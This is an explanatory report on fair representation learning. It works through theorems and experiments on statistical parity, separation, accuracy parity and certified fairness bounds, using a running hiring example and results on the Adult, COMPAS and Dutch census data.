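Separating scores from decisions can also reconcile calibration with statistical parity. The employer with perfect records attains Zhao and Gordon's bound by selecting 45 people from each group. In group 0, the same construction gives selected people a score of 45/45 = 1 and rejected people a score of 15/55 = 0.27. In group 1, the scores are 30/45 = 0.67 and 0. These scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives equal selection rates. The joint error is still 0.3, because the decisions haven't changed.

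## Which kinds of fairness can a representation offer when base rates differ?

A group-invariant representation guarantees statistical parity for every classifier that uses it, but the employer has to accept some errors as a result. A perfect classifier satisfies both accuracy parity and separation, so in principle neither criterion has to reduce accuracy. An encoder can guarantee separation for any classifier later built on its representation. It can't guarantee accuracy parity for all such classifiers, although a theorem by Zhao and Gordon seems to suggest that it can.

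### Accuracy parity

The theorem limits the error gap, the absolute difference between the groups' error rates. For every classifier that reads only $Z$,

$$|e_0-e_1| \;\le\; n_0+n_1+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1)+\min(D_0,D_1).$$

- The noise $n_a$ is the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach in group $a$ using $Z$. The best rule for a group selects the people whose $Z$ makes them more likely to be qualified than not. If $Z$ determines who is qualified within the group, the noise is 0.
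- The total variation distance measures how far apart the groups' representations are, as before.
- The disagreement $D_a$ is the fraction of group $a$ for whom the two groups' best rules give different decisions.

Zhao and Gordon state the theorem for the features $X$, but it holds for any input. Applying it to a representation $Z$ requires using the noise and the best rules for $Z$, because an encoder that discards information about the outcome adds noise.

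The proof compares the classifier with each group's best rule instead of the labels, which changes each group's error rate by at most that group's noise. For group 0, this gives the rate at which the classifier disagrees with group 0's best rule. Replacing that rule with group 1's changes the rate by at most $D_0$. Disagreement with group 1's rule is the same event in both groups, so its probability differs between them by at most the total variation distance. Replacing group 1's rule with group 0's in group 1 instead gives the version with $D_1$.

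In the abstract of the journal version, Zhao and Gordon conclude that fair representations lead to accuracy parity if the groups' best classifiers are close. If the representation is group-invariant and the best classifiers are identical, only the noise remains in the bound on the accuracy gap. But that noise can't be small if the base rates differ.

To see why, follow the same route with selection rates. Group 0's best rule selects a share of group 0 that is within $n_0$ of $p_0$. Group 1's best rule selects a share of group 0 within $D_0$ of that, and a share of group 1 within $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1)$ of its share of group 0. This last share is within $n_1$ of $p_1$. By the triangle inequality,

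$$|p_0-p_1| \;\le\; n_0+D_0+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z_1)+n_1,$$

and the same holds with $D_1$. The terms in the theorem therefore always sum to at least the base-rate gap, so the theorem can never certify a smaller error gap than that.

A better proof could not guarantee accuracy parity, because the theorem covers every classifier that reads $Z$, including one that selects everybody. In the running example, that classifier errs on 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, an error gap of 0.3, regardless of the encoder. Accuracy parity therefore depends on the classifier as well as the representation.

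Two one-bit representations can have the same bound but lead to classifiers with different error gaps. Suppose the employer has perfect records and gives vendors only the decision of a classifier that satisfies parity with the fewest possible errors. If the classifier selects 45 people from each group, it makes 15 errors in each. If it selects 55 from each, it makes 5 errors in group 0 and 25 in group 1. Both bits are group-invariant, the best rule for either group is to copy the bit, and the noise terms sum to 0.30. The theorem therefore gives the same limit for both, but copying the bit produces an error gap of 0 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

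Adversarial training also did little for accuracy parity in Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data. The strongest setting cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028, but it cut the gap between the groups' error rates only from 0.115 to 0.112. Intermediate settings brought the error gap to 0.106. Zhao and Gordon attribute the slow change to noise and to differences between the groups' best prediction rules.

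### Conditional alignment

To guarantee separation, an encoder has to give $Z$ the same distribution in both groups among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people. The data-processing inequality then applies within each outcome, so every classifier that uses $Z$ has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across the groups. The overall distribution of $Z$ can still differ between the groups, because they contain qualified and unqualified people in different proportions.

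Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train an encoder to do this with two adversaries. As Beutel and colleagues had found, an adversary that sees only people with a positive outcome pushes the encoder toward equal opportunity. A second adversary for people with a negative outcome extends the aim to separation. The method also replaces ordinary error with balanced error, here the sum of the false negative and false positive rates. Writing $B$ for balanced error and $B_y$ for balanced error among people with outcome $y$, the objective is

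$$\min_{g,\,h}\;\max_{a_0,\,a_1}\;\Big[B\big(h(Z),Y\big)-\lambda\Big(B_0\big(a_0(Z),A\big)+B_1\big(a_1(Z),A\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that adversary $a_0$ receives only data on people with a negative outcome and $a_1$ only data on people with a positive one. Optimizing the error count directly is intractable, so the algorithm uses cross-entropy as a smooth substitute. It also weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. In the Adult data, where 24.6% of people have a high income, a mistake about a high earner counts about three times as much as a mistake about anyone else. The algorithm needs group membership during training but not afterwards.

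### What separation implies for errors

If the alignment is exact, both groups have the same false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR), and each group's error rate is a weighted average of the two:

$$e_a=p_a\,\mathrm{FNR}+(1-p_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Neither group's error rate can exceed the larger of FNR and FPR. Adding the two groups' equations shows that the joint error is at most twice the balanced error, which is the bound Zhao and colleagues guarantee. In the running example, the joint error is exactly $0.9\,\mathrm{FNR}+1.1\,\mathrm{FPR}$, so the bound is about twice the actual joint error.

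Subtracting the equations gives the error gap:

$$|e_0-e_1|=|p_0-p_1|\cdot|\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}|.$$

The imperfect classifier from the first example has an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.1, so its error gap is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If both rates were 0.2, the error rate would be 0.2 in each group, so a classifier can satisfy separation and accuracy parity together without being perfect.

Training on balanced error makes this more likely but doesn't ensure it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error gap of any classifier is at most the base-rate gap times the balanced error, plus twice the separation gap (the larger of the groups' differences in true and false positive rates), so a low balanced error helps keep the error gap small. But suppose the employer can choose between a classifier with a false negative rate of 0.3 and no false positives, and one with false negative and false positive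 rates of 0.2 each. Minimizing balanced error favors the first, which has an error gap of 0.09, even though the second has no error gap.

Under conditional alignment, the lower bound on joint error vanishes only for a perfect classifier. For a separated classifier that does at least as well as chance, the bound (the base-rate gap minus the parity gap) equals the base-rate gap times the balanced error. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe alignment as an escape from the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the bound "vanishes". Alignment does permit a perfect classifier, which exact parity rules out, but an encoder that maps everybody to the same point also satisfies it, so alignment doesn't make a representation informative.

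On the Adult data, their method reduced the error gap almost to zero at its strongest setting, while the gap for every other method stayed around 0.12. But their method also had a higher joint error, which they attribute to using balanced error on data with few high earners. On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants have a positive label, their method lost the least accuracy of the fair representation methods. A variant with ordinary error for the predictor and balanced error for the adversaries also reduced the separation gap on Adult better than LAFTR, which has a single adversary.

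### Alignment compared with invariance

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* compares the two kinds of representation on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The researchers widened the base-rate gaps by removing half the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. The table gives results for three datasets. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the model predicts the outcome.

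| Dataset and representation | Area under the ROC curve | Parity gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, unconstrained | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, trained for invariance | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, trained for alignment | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census, unconstrained | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census, trained for invariance | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census, trained for alignment | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
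| COMPAS, unconstrained | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, trained for invariance | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| COMPAS, trained for alignment | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Invariance lowered the area by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets, and alignment lowered it by at most 0.03. Invariance also widened the separation gap on four of the five tabular datasets, but narrowed it on the fifth, COMPAS, and on both X-ray tasks. These results are consistent with the theory, which rules out a separation gap of zero for an informative invariant representation but doesn't rule out a gap smaller than the unconstrained model's. Alignment gave the smallest separation gap in every case except a crime dataset, where each row describes a community and one group had fewer than 80 rows. None of the trained representations was exactly invariant or aligned.

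Alignment also survives a change in base rates, provided that the distribution of features stays the same among each group's qualified people and among its unqualified people. This is because alignment only requires the groups to match within each outcome, regardless of how common the outcome is. Invariance doesn't survive such a change. For example, the one-bit representation that selects 45 people from each group gives a 1 to 75% of the qualified people in group 0 and to none of the unqualified ones. If group 0's base rate fell from 0.6 to 0.4, its share of 1s would fall from 45% to 30%, and the bit would no longer be group-invariant.

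The paper tested this by training on data with equal base rates and evaluating on data with increasingly unequal ones. The invariant representation's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The aligned representation's separation gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

According to the paper, there is no reason to prefer invariance to alignment. That is sound advice for someone who wants equal error rates, but an employer who wants equal selection rates would gain little from alignment on the Dutch data, where alignment left a parity gap of 0.27.

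### What alignment hides

With an aligned representation, people who share the same representation $z$ have different odds of being qualified depending on their group. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the group's overall odds times the ratio of the probability of $z$ among qualified people in that group to its probability among unqualified people in that group. Alignment makes this ratio the same in both groups. The overall odds are 1.5 in group 0 and 3/7 in group 1, so at every $z$ the odds of being qualified are 3.5 times as high in group 0.

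For example, suppose some value of $z$ is equally common among qualified and unqualified people. Of the applicants with this value, 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1 are qualified. The best decision is to select them in group 0 and reject them in group 1, but a vendor who sees only $z$ has to treat both groups the same. The vendor's score also can't be calibrated in both groups, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues gave.

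Alignment can also erase real differences among people with the same outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* gives the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. To make sick patients' representations match across groups, the encoder has to give the same $z$ to patients from different groups whose severities differ. A doctor who used $z$ to decide how urgently to treat someone would then be misled, even though $z$ predicts the disease's presence equally well in both groups.

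Aligning the groups within each outcome also requires knowing the outcome. Luo and colleagues extend their confidence limit from parity to separation, provided that labels for the later task are available. They test people with positive and negative outcomes separately, and allow each test half of the total probability of failure. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) measures misalignment by conditional mutual information, which is how much the representation reveals about the group to someone who already knows the outcome. It is zero exactly when the alignment is perfect.

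### Parity and separation together

A regulator might want a representation that is both group-invariant and aligned, because every classifier built on it would have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, such a representation carries no information about the outcome. Their proof extends the last section's result from a single yes-or-no classifier to everything a representation contains.

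Write $Z_a^+$ and $Z_a^-$ for the distributions of the representation among qualified and unqualified people in group $a$. The group's overall distribution is a mixture of the two:

$$Z_a=p_a Z_a^+ +(1-p_a)Z_a^- .$$

Subtract group 1's equation from group 0's, then add and subtract $p_0Z_1^+ +(1-p_0)Z_1^-$, which is what group 1's distribution would be if it had group 0's base rate. Collecting terms gives

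$$Z_0-Z_1=\underbrace{p_0\,(Z_0^+-Z_1^+)+(1-p_0)\,(Z_0^--Z_1^-)}_{\text{differences within each outcome}}+\underbrace{(p_0-p_1)\,(Z_1^+-Z_1^-)}_{\text{base-rate gap}\,\times\,\text{signal}} .$$

To tell qualified people from unqualified people, a classifier needs the signal, which is the difference between their representations. Invariance makes the left-hand side zero and alignment makes the differences within each outcome zero, which leaves $(p_0-p_1)(Z_1^+-Z_1^-)=0$. If the base rates differ, the representations of qualified and unqualified people in group 1 must therefore have the same distribution. By alignment, the same is true in group 0.

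The identity also shows how much unfairness a given amount of signal requires. For a yes-or-no classifier, the signal in group $a$ is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the parity gap and $\rho$ the separation gap. The differences within each outcome have weights that sum to 1, so together they contribute at most $\rho$, and

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_a|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|p_0-p_1|}$$

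in each group. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same inequality for whole representations, with differences measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a chosen class of functions. The argument works equally well with total variation distance.

Suppose the employer's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. The signal is 0.6, so the parity gap must be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which matches the difference between the selection rates of 0.56 in group 0 and 0.38 in group 1. To keep the same signal in both groups with a parity gap of 0.05, the employer would have to accept a separation gap of at least 0.13. If the base-rate gap were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the two gaps would need to sum to at least 0.018.

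When the employer with perfect records selects 45 people from each group, the parity gap is 0 and all of the unfairness appears in the separation gap. The true positive rates are 0.75 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and the false positive rates are 0 and 0.21, so the separation gap is 0.25. That gap is large enough to allow signals of 0.75 in group 0 and 0.79 in group 1.

### The frontier between fairness and signal

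The inequality limits the signal but doesn't show that an encoder can reach the limit. Matsui Smola and Smola reach it by starting from an aligned representation and replacing $Z$ with a constant for a randomly chosen fraction of people. If a fraction $\lambda$ keep their original $Z$, every difference between distributions is multiplied by $\lambda$. The separation gap stays at zero, and the parity gap and the signal shrink in the same proportion.

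In hiring, this amounts to rejecting some applicants by lottery without assessing them. The table starts from the classifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The last column gives the lowest joint error possible for any separated classifier with the same parity gap.

| Share of applicants assessed | TPR | FPR | Signal | Parity gap | Joint error | Lowest joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
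| 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column comes from a bound in the same paper. If $p$ is the base rate of the whole population, a separated classifier's overall error is at least

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{|p_0-p_1|}\right).$$

With groups of equal size, $p$ is 0.45 and the joint error is twice the overall error. At a parity gap of 0.09, the minimum joint error is 0.63, three times the 0.21 that Zhao and Gordon's inequality gives when separation is not required. An employer who insists on equal error rates therefore gives up much more accuracy for each reduction in the parity gap.

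The frontier is a straight line up to the strongest signal the data allow under exact separation. With perfect records, the line ends at a signal of 1 and a parity gap of 0.3. With the two-value score of 0.7 and 0.2, it ends at a signal of 0.24 and a parity gap of 0.07. The most informative separated decision for this score selects about 71% of the people in group 0 who score 0.7. In group 1, it selects everyone who scores 0.7 and 37.5% of those who score 0.2. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 0.43. A cutoff between 0.2 and 0.7 would raise the signal to 0.33 in group 0 and 0.38 in group 1, but it would violate separation because the false positive rates would be 0.60 and 0.09.

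Matsui Smola and Smola find the frontier beyond the straight line with a linear program that gives each group its own random mixture of score thresholds. The true and false positive rates are averages over the thresholds, so they depend linearly on the mixture. For each limit on $\varepsilon+\rho$, the program finds the mixture with the strongest signal. Adding the two gaps treats a percentage point in either gap as equally bad, but an employer or a court might well weigh them differently.

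## Can one representation guarantee fairness for every later task?

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a regulator could clean a dataset once and then let anyone build any classifier on the result. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee fairness in general, because the population or the prediction task may change after the regulator fixes the representation. If the population stays the same, a representation can still guarantee statistical parity for every later task, and researchers have developed certificates that bound how unfair any later classifier can be.

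### Three kinds of users

How much protection a representation has to provide depends on who uses it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of users:

- A malicious user wants to discriminate against a group. A representation protects against this user only if every classifier that reads it is fair.
- An accuracy-driven user minimizes error and ignores fairness. Here it is enough that every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair.
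- A fairness-driven user is looking for a fair classifier that is reasonably accurate. The representation only has to permit one.

Suppose three employers of these kinds receive perfect records that include group membership, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 as before. The malicious employer can select all of group 0 and nobody from group 1, for a parity gap of 1. The accuracy-driven employer selects the qualified people, for a gap of 0.3. The fairness-driven employer can select 45 people from each group, which reduces the gap to 0 but gives a joint error of 0.3. A group-invariant representation would force the gap to 0 for all three. Most work on fair representations is meant to provide this protection against malicious users, which is the strongest kind.

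### When the population changes

Lechner and colleagues first claim that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision has very unequal selection rates in some population. Such a classifier selects at least one person and rejects at least one other. If these two people belong to different groups, then in a population made up half of people like the first and half of people like the second, the classifier selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If they belong to the same group, the classifier must also either select or reject any third person from the other group, so that person can replace whichever of the first two received the same decision.

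Any representation with at least two values permits such a classifier, so no informative representation can guarantee parity in every possible population. The populations in this proof are extreme, but ordinary differences between applicant pools also cause problems.

A change in base rates alone can break parity for the one-bit representation that selects 45 people from each group. Suppose a second employer advertises a similar job elsewhere, and the base rates among its applicants are 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. If the bit still equals 1 for 75% of the qualified people in group 0 and for none of the unqualified ones, it now equals 1 for 60% of group 0 and, as before, 45% of group 1. If the employer selects everyone whose bit is 1, the parity gap is 0.15.

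The second employer can't fix this using only the bit. Any classifier that treats people with a 1 differently from people with a 0 selects the two groups at different rates, so parity requires ignoring the bit. The lowest joint error the employer can then reach is 0.9, by selecting everyone. With the original records and group membership, it could have satisfied parity with a joint error of 0.5.

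Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out when parity survives this kind of change, in which base rates move but the features of qualified and unqualified people in each group stay the same. If group $a$'s base rate changes by $\Delta_a$, its selection rate changes by $\Delta_a(\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_a)$. A classifier that satisfied parity before the change therefore satisfies it afterwards only if

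$$\Delta_0(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_0)=\Delta_1(\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_1).$$

For the one-bit representation, the two differences in parentheses are 0.75 and 0.79. If both base rates rose by 0.1, the parity gap would be 0.004. The gap is 0.15 in the second pool because only group 0's base rate changed.

Asiaee and Aryan also propose a repair that estimates the new base rates from unlabeled data, uses them to correct each person's score, and chooses new thresholds for each group. This requires detailed scores and group membership, which a fair representation usually doesn't provide.

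Lechner and colleagues give the example of a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other. The branch uses a representation designed on data with 10,000 people from the first group and 20,000 from the second. The different ratio of group sizes doesn't affect parity by itself, since each selection rate is calculated within one group. Parity fails if the branch's applicants differ from the people of the same group in the original data.

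Like alignment, separation still holds when only the base rates change, as Asiaee and Aryan prove. Developers often cause such changes by dropping or duplicating cases to balance a dataset, according to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* But if the features of qualified people can change too, separation isn't guaranteed in general either. For example, a classifier might select 80% of the qualified people in each group. In a new pool, the qualified people from group 0 might all resemble those it selects, while those from group 1 might all resemble those it rejects. The true positive rates would then be 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1.

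### Two tasks in the same population

Lechner and colleagues' main theorem considers two tasks on the same population. If a representation permits a perfect classifier for each task, it can't guarantee that every classifier satisfies separation on both tasks, unless the groups have equal base rates on both. The theorem needs exceptions for tasks whose labels are identical or exact opposites, because a representation that reveals only the label then permits perfect classifiers and guarantees separation on both tasks.

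For example, suppose the same 200 applicants might work in engineering or in sales:

| Qualified for | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 30 | 15 |
| Engineering only | 30 | 15 |
| Sales only | 20 | 35 |
| Neither | 20 | 35 |

The base rate for engineering is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and the base rate for sales is 0.5 in both groups. A representation that permits perfect hiring for both jobs also lets a malicious sales manager hire the people qualified in engineering. This selects 60% of the qualified salespeople in group 0 and 30% of those in group 1, so separation fails for the sales job.

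The lemma behind the theorem generalizes this example. Any user can apply either perfect classifier to either job, so both classifiers must satisfy separation for both jobs.

1. For the engineering classifier to satisfy separation on sales, the ratio of "both jobs" to "sales only" has to be the same in each group, and so does the ratio of "engineering only" to "neither".
2. For the sales classifier to satisfy separation on engineering, the ratios of "both jobs" to "engineering only" and of "sales only" to "neither" have to match as well.
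3. These ratios connect all four rows, so each row must contain the same share of both groups. The base rates are then equal for both jobs.

If the two tasks have identical labels, only the rows "both jobs" and "neither" contain anyone, and none of the ratios connects them. The same is true of "engineering only" and "sales only" if the labels are opposite.

The risk the theorem identifies comes from malicious users. A sales manager who wanted accuracy would use the perfect sales classifier, which satisfies separation for sales whatever the base rates are. The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks, and Lechner and colleagues leave a version for imperfect classifiers to future work.

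No representation can guarantee predictive parity against malicious users, even for a single task, if the groups' base rates differ. With any representation, an employer can select everybody, and the share of qualified people among those selected from each group then equals that group's base rate.

### Removing a feature

Lechner and colleagues show that when a user aims for accuracy, removing a feature can raise or lower unfairness, depending on which other features are available. This matters for regulators, who might try to ban features that make decisions less fair if no representation is safe for every purpose. "Ban the box" policies, for example, stop employers from using applicants' criminal history.

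Suppose each group contains three unqualified people. An employer can tell from its data who is qualified, except for three people whose data are identical. Two of them are qualified, and the third is an unqualified person from group 1. The most accurate classifier selects all three, so its false positive rate is 1/3 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. A skills test that identifies the unqualified person would remove the error, so banning the test raises the separation gap from 0 to 1/3.

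Now suppose neither the data nor the test can distinguish a second set of three people, two qualified and one unqualified from group 0. Without the test, the classifier wrongly selects one unqualified person from each group, and the separation gap is 0. With the test, it corrects only the error in group 1, and the gap is 1/3. Banning the test now removes the gap but adds one mistake.

For the other two kinds of users, the direction of the effect is always the same. An extra feature never reduces what a malicious user can do and never removes an option from a fairness-driven user, but the size of the effect depends on the other features. Lechner and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, each equally common in both groups. Neither feature alone reveals anything about group membership, but their values always agree in one group and always differ in the other, so together they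 identify everyone's group.

### What a fixed population allows

Lechner and colleagues accept that a representation can guarantee parity for every later classifier if its designer knows the population and the population doesn't change. The definition of parity doesn't involve the outcome, so a group-invariant representation protects against all three kinds of users, even on tasks nobody has thought of yet.

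The lower bound on joint error varies with the task because it equals the task's base-rate gap. In the table of applicants, it is 0.3 for engineering and 0 for sales. A single two-bit representation can attain both bounds. The first bit records who is qualified for sales. In each group, 50 people have each value of this bit, and the second bit marks 20 of each 50, choosing qualified engineers first. Every combination of bits is then equally common in both groups. An employer who uses the first bit to select people for sales makes no errors. An employer who uses the second bit to select engineers rejects 20 qualified people from group 0 and selects 10 unqualified people from group 1, for a joint error of 0.3.

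Shen and colleagues extend the guarantee to separation and calibration, though only approximately and only for some tasks. They describe a representation by two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the groups. The second, $\beta$, limits how far the representation falls short of distinguishing positive from negative outcomes on the task, so that $\beta=0$ permits a perfect classifier. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, covering parity, separation and calibration, are all at most

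$$C\,\max(\alpha,\beta)$$

for every classifier that reads the representation, where the constant $C$ depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes. They find the exact limits by linear programming.

When base rates differ, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't both be 0. For base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, Shen and colleagues' formula requires $\beta$ to be at least about $0.09-0.30\alpha$. This bound is loose, since at $\alpha=0$ it gives about 0.09, while the smallest possible $\beta$ is 0.27. The best group-invariant representation reaches 0.27 by selecting 60 people from each group, including 30 of the 110 unqualified people. The representation that selects 45 from each group has a $\beta$ of 0.30, and no classifier that uses it has a separation gap above 0.25.

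A designer who doesn't know the later tasks can't calculate $\beta$ for them. Shen and colleagues therefore train the representation to retain as much general information as possible while keeping the groups' distributions close. They consider the lack of a guarantee for other tasks a minor problem, because people are unlikely to deploy a classifier for an outcome that the representation can't predict well. That argument is reasonable for users who want accurate predictions, but a malicious user has no reason to care whether the classifier is accurate.

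### How a certificate works

To guarantee approximate parity, a designer must know how far apart the groups' representations are. A trained adversary gives only a lower limit on this distance. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, obtain an upper limit by restricting the encoder to a finite number of values. They use a decision tree that divides people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation.

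With finitely many cells, the balanced accuracy of the best adversary, which guesses the group more likely to land in each cell, is

$$\sum_i P(z_i)\,\max\!\left(\frac{P(A=0\mid z_i)}{2P(A=0)},\;\frac{P(A=1\mid z_i)}{2P(A=1)}\right).$$

FARE estimates an upper limit on this sum as follows.

1. Train the tree to produce cells whose members tend to have the same outcome but belong to different groups.
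2. Use the training data to calculate confidence limits for the groups' shares of the population.
3. Count the members of each group in each cell, using data that played no part in training, and calculate confidence limits for the shares within the cells.
4. Insert the least favorable values into the formula, average over the cells with a third set of data, and add a margin for sampling error in that average.
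5. Double the result and subtract 1 to get the certificate, an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that reads the cells.

Jovanović and colleagues set the confidence limits so that the whole procedure fails with a probability of at most 5%.

The earlier encoder with three bands has a total variation distance of 0.25. If each of the three datasets contained 10,000 people from each group, in exactly the proportions of that example, the certificate would be about 0.31. With 100 people from each group, it would be above 0.9. Subtracting the certified parity gap from the base-rate gap gives a lower limit on joint error. With a base-rate gap of 0.3, even the larger datasets would give no positive lower limit, although the true bound is 0.05.

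Jovanović and colleagues grouped patients in health insurance data by age and tested a representation of the data with a certificate of 39.1%. Their original classifier on this representation had a parity gap of 26.2%. They then trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 had parity gaps below the certificate. Certificates were often much looser on new tasks. For five medical predictions that the designers had not trained for, representations with a measured gap of at most 0.05 had certificates between 0.12 and 0.57.

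More cells make the representation more informative but leave fewer people in each cell for estimating the groups' shares. In one series of runs, raising the limit on cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2%. The certificate rose from 0.14 to 0.30, even though the measured parity gap fell from 0.08 to 0.06.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) proves a limit for new prediction models trained on a representation, but only for models in a specified class of functions of limited size. A malicious user could choose a model outside that class. FARE's certificate avoids this problem because it covers every way of assigning decisions to cells.

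Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, tests a trained adversary on separate data. The designer chooses a limit on the parity gap and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. When Luo and colleagues set that probability to 10%, FRG's representations stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs. Several other methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE's representations also stayed within the limit reliably, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit. FRG can use more flexible encoders than FARE, but it has to train its adversary, whereas FARE can calculate the best adversary's decision in each cell.

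### When a shift voids a certificate

A certificate applies to the population the designer drew the data from. A new task or a change in how the outcome depends on the features doesn't affect it, because the calculation uses only representations and group membership. A change in the relative size of the groups doesn't affect the true distance either. The certificate can fail if the distribution of representations within a group changes.

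The triangle inequality limits the damage. Write $T$ for the certificate and $Z'_a$ for the distribution of the representation in group $a$ in the new population. If the certificate was valid originally, then

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z'_0,Z'_1)\;\le\;T+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_0,Z'_0)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z_1,Z'_1).$$

If only the base rates change, each of the last two terms is at most the change in the corresponding group's base rate. In the second employer example, the original distance was 0 and group 0's base rate rose by 0.2, so the new parity gap could be at most 0.2, and it was 0.15. Small shifts therefore weaken a certificate only slightly, and the nearly total unfairness in Lechner and colleagues' first claim requires a large shift.

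The inequality helps only if someone knows how much the population has changed. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results were somewhat worse. A user who suspects a shift can calculate a new certificate from a sample of the new population. The sample must include each person's group but not their outcome, which may take years to observe for a loan or a job.

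Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead allow for some shift in advance. They calculate a classifier's worst unfairness over all populations within a chosen distance of the observed data, where distance measures how far people's features have to move. Their method certifies one given classifier, so a regulator couldn't use it to certify every classifier that others might build on a representation. It also assumes that the proportion of people with each combination of group and outcome stays the same. The second employer's applicants have a higher base rate in group 0, so the certificate wouldn't cover them however large a distance the auditor chose.

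## How close do trained models come to the theoretical limits?

On the Adult data, the same network has a joint error well above Zhao and Gordon's lower bound whether or not it is trained against an adversary. Most of the error occurs because income is hard to predict. Measuring how much error a fairness method adds requires comparing it with the best possible classifier for the data, which researchers can only estimate from a finite sample.

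### The 2019 experiment on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested their theory by training networks to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. They trained on 30,162 people and tested on 15,060, each described by 114 numbers. The basic network had three hidden layers, with 500, 200 and 100 units. The debiased version added an adversary with a single hidden layer of 50 units, which took the output of the network's last hidden layer as input and was trained to predict the person's gender. All runs used the same learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of training epochs, so only the adversary and its weight differed.

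The table gives the results. The lower bound in the last column is the base-rate gap (0.197) minus the parity gap. The bottom row follows from the base rates, 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and is not from the experiment.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Joint error | Error gap | Parity gap | Lower bound on joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
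| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |
| Reject everyone | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 |

The bound never constrains these networks. Even at exact parity it is only 0.197, and the network without an adversary already has a joint error of 0.275. Zhao and Gordon correctly describe the rise in joint error as consistent with their theory, but a constant joint error of 0.275 would have been consistent with it too.

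Most of the reduction in the parity gap added little error. Between no adversary and a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by 0.157 and joint error rose by only 0.020, or about 0.13 percentage points for each point of parity gap. Reversing the best decisions for people with scores of about 0.44 or 0.56 would add error at the same rate, and the theoretical frontier starts out similarly flat.

Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 raised the joint error by 0.065 but lowered the parity gap by only 0.004. The theory doesn't require nearly this much additional error. Someone could take the network trained with a weight of 5 and reject a random eighth of all people regardless of its predictions. Both selection rates would fall by an eighth, which would lower the parity gap to 0.028. The joint error would be 7/8 of 0.295 plus 1/8 of 0.423, or about 0.311. The network trained with a weight of 50 has the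 same parity gap but a joint error of 0.360.

The error gap hardly changed because both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy. The joint error and the error gap together imply that the error rate rose from 0.195 to 0.236 for men and from 0.080 to 0.124 for women. At the end, the network's error rate for women was higher than the 0.113 it would have had by rejecting all of them. Even a well-trained classifier can have this problem under parity, because selecting women about as often as men means selecting many women with lower incomes.

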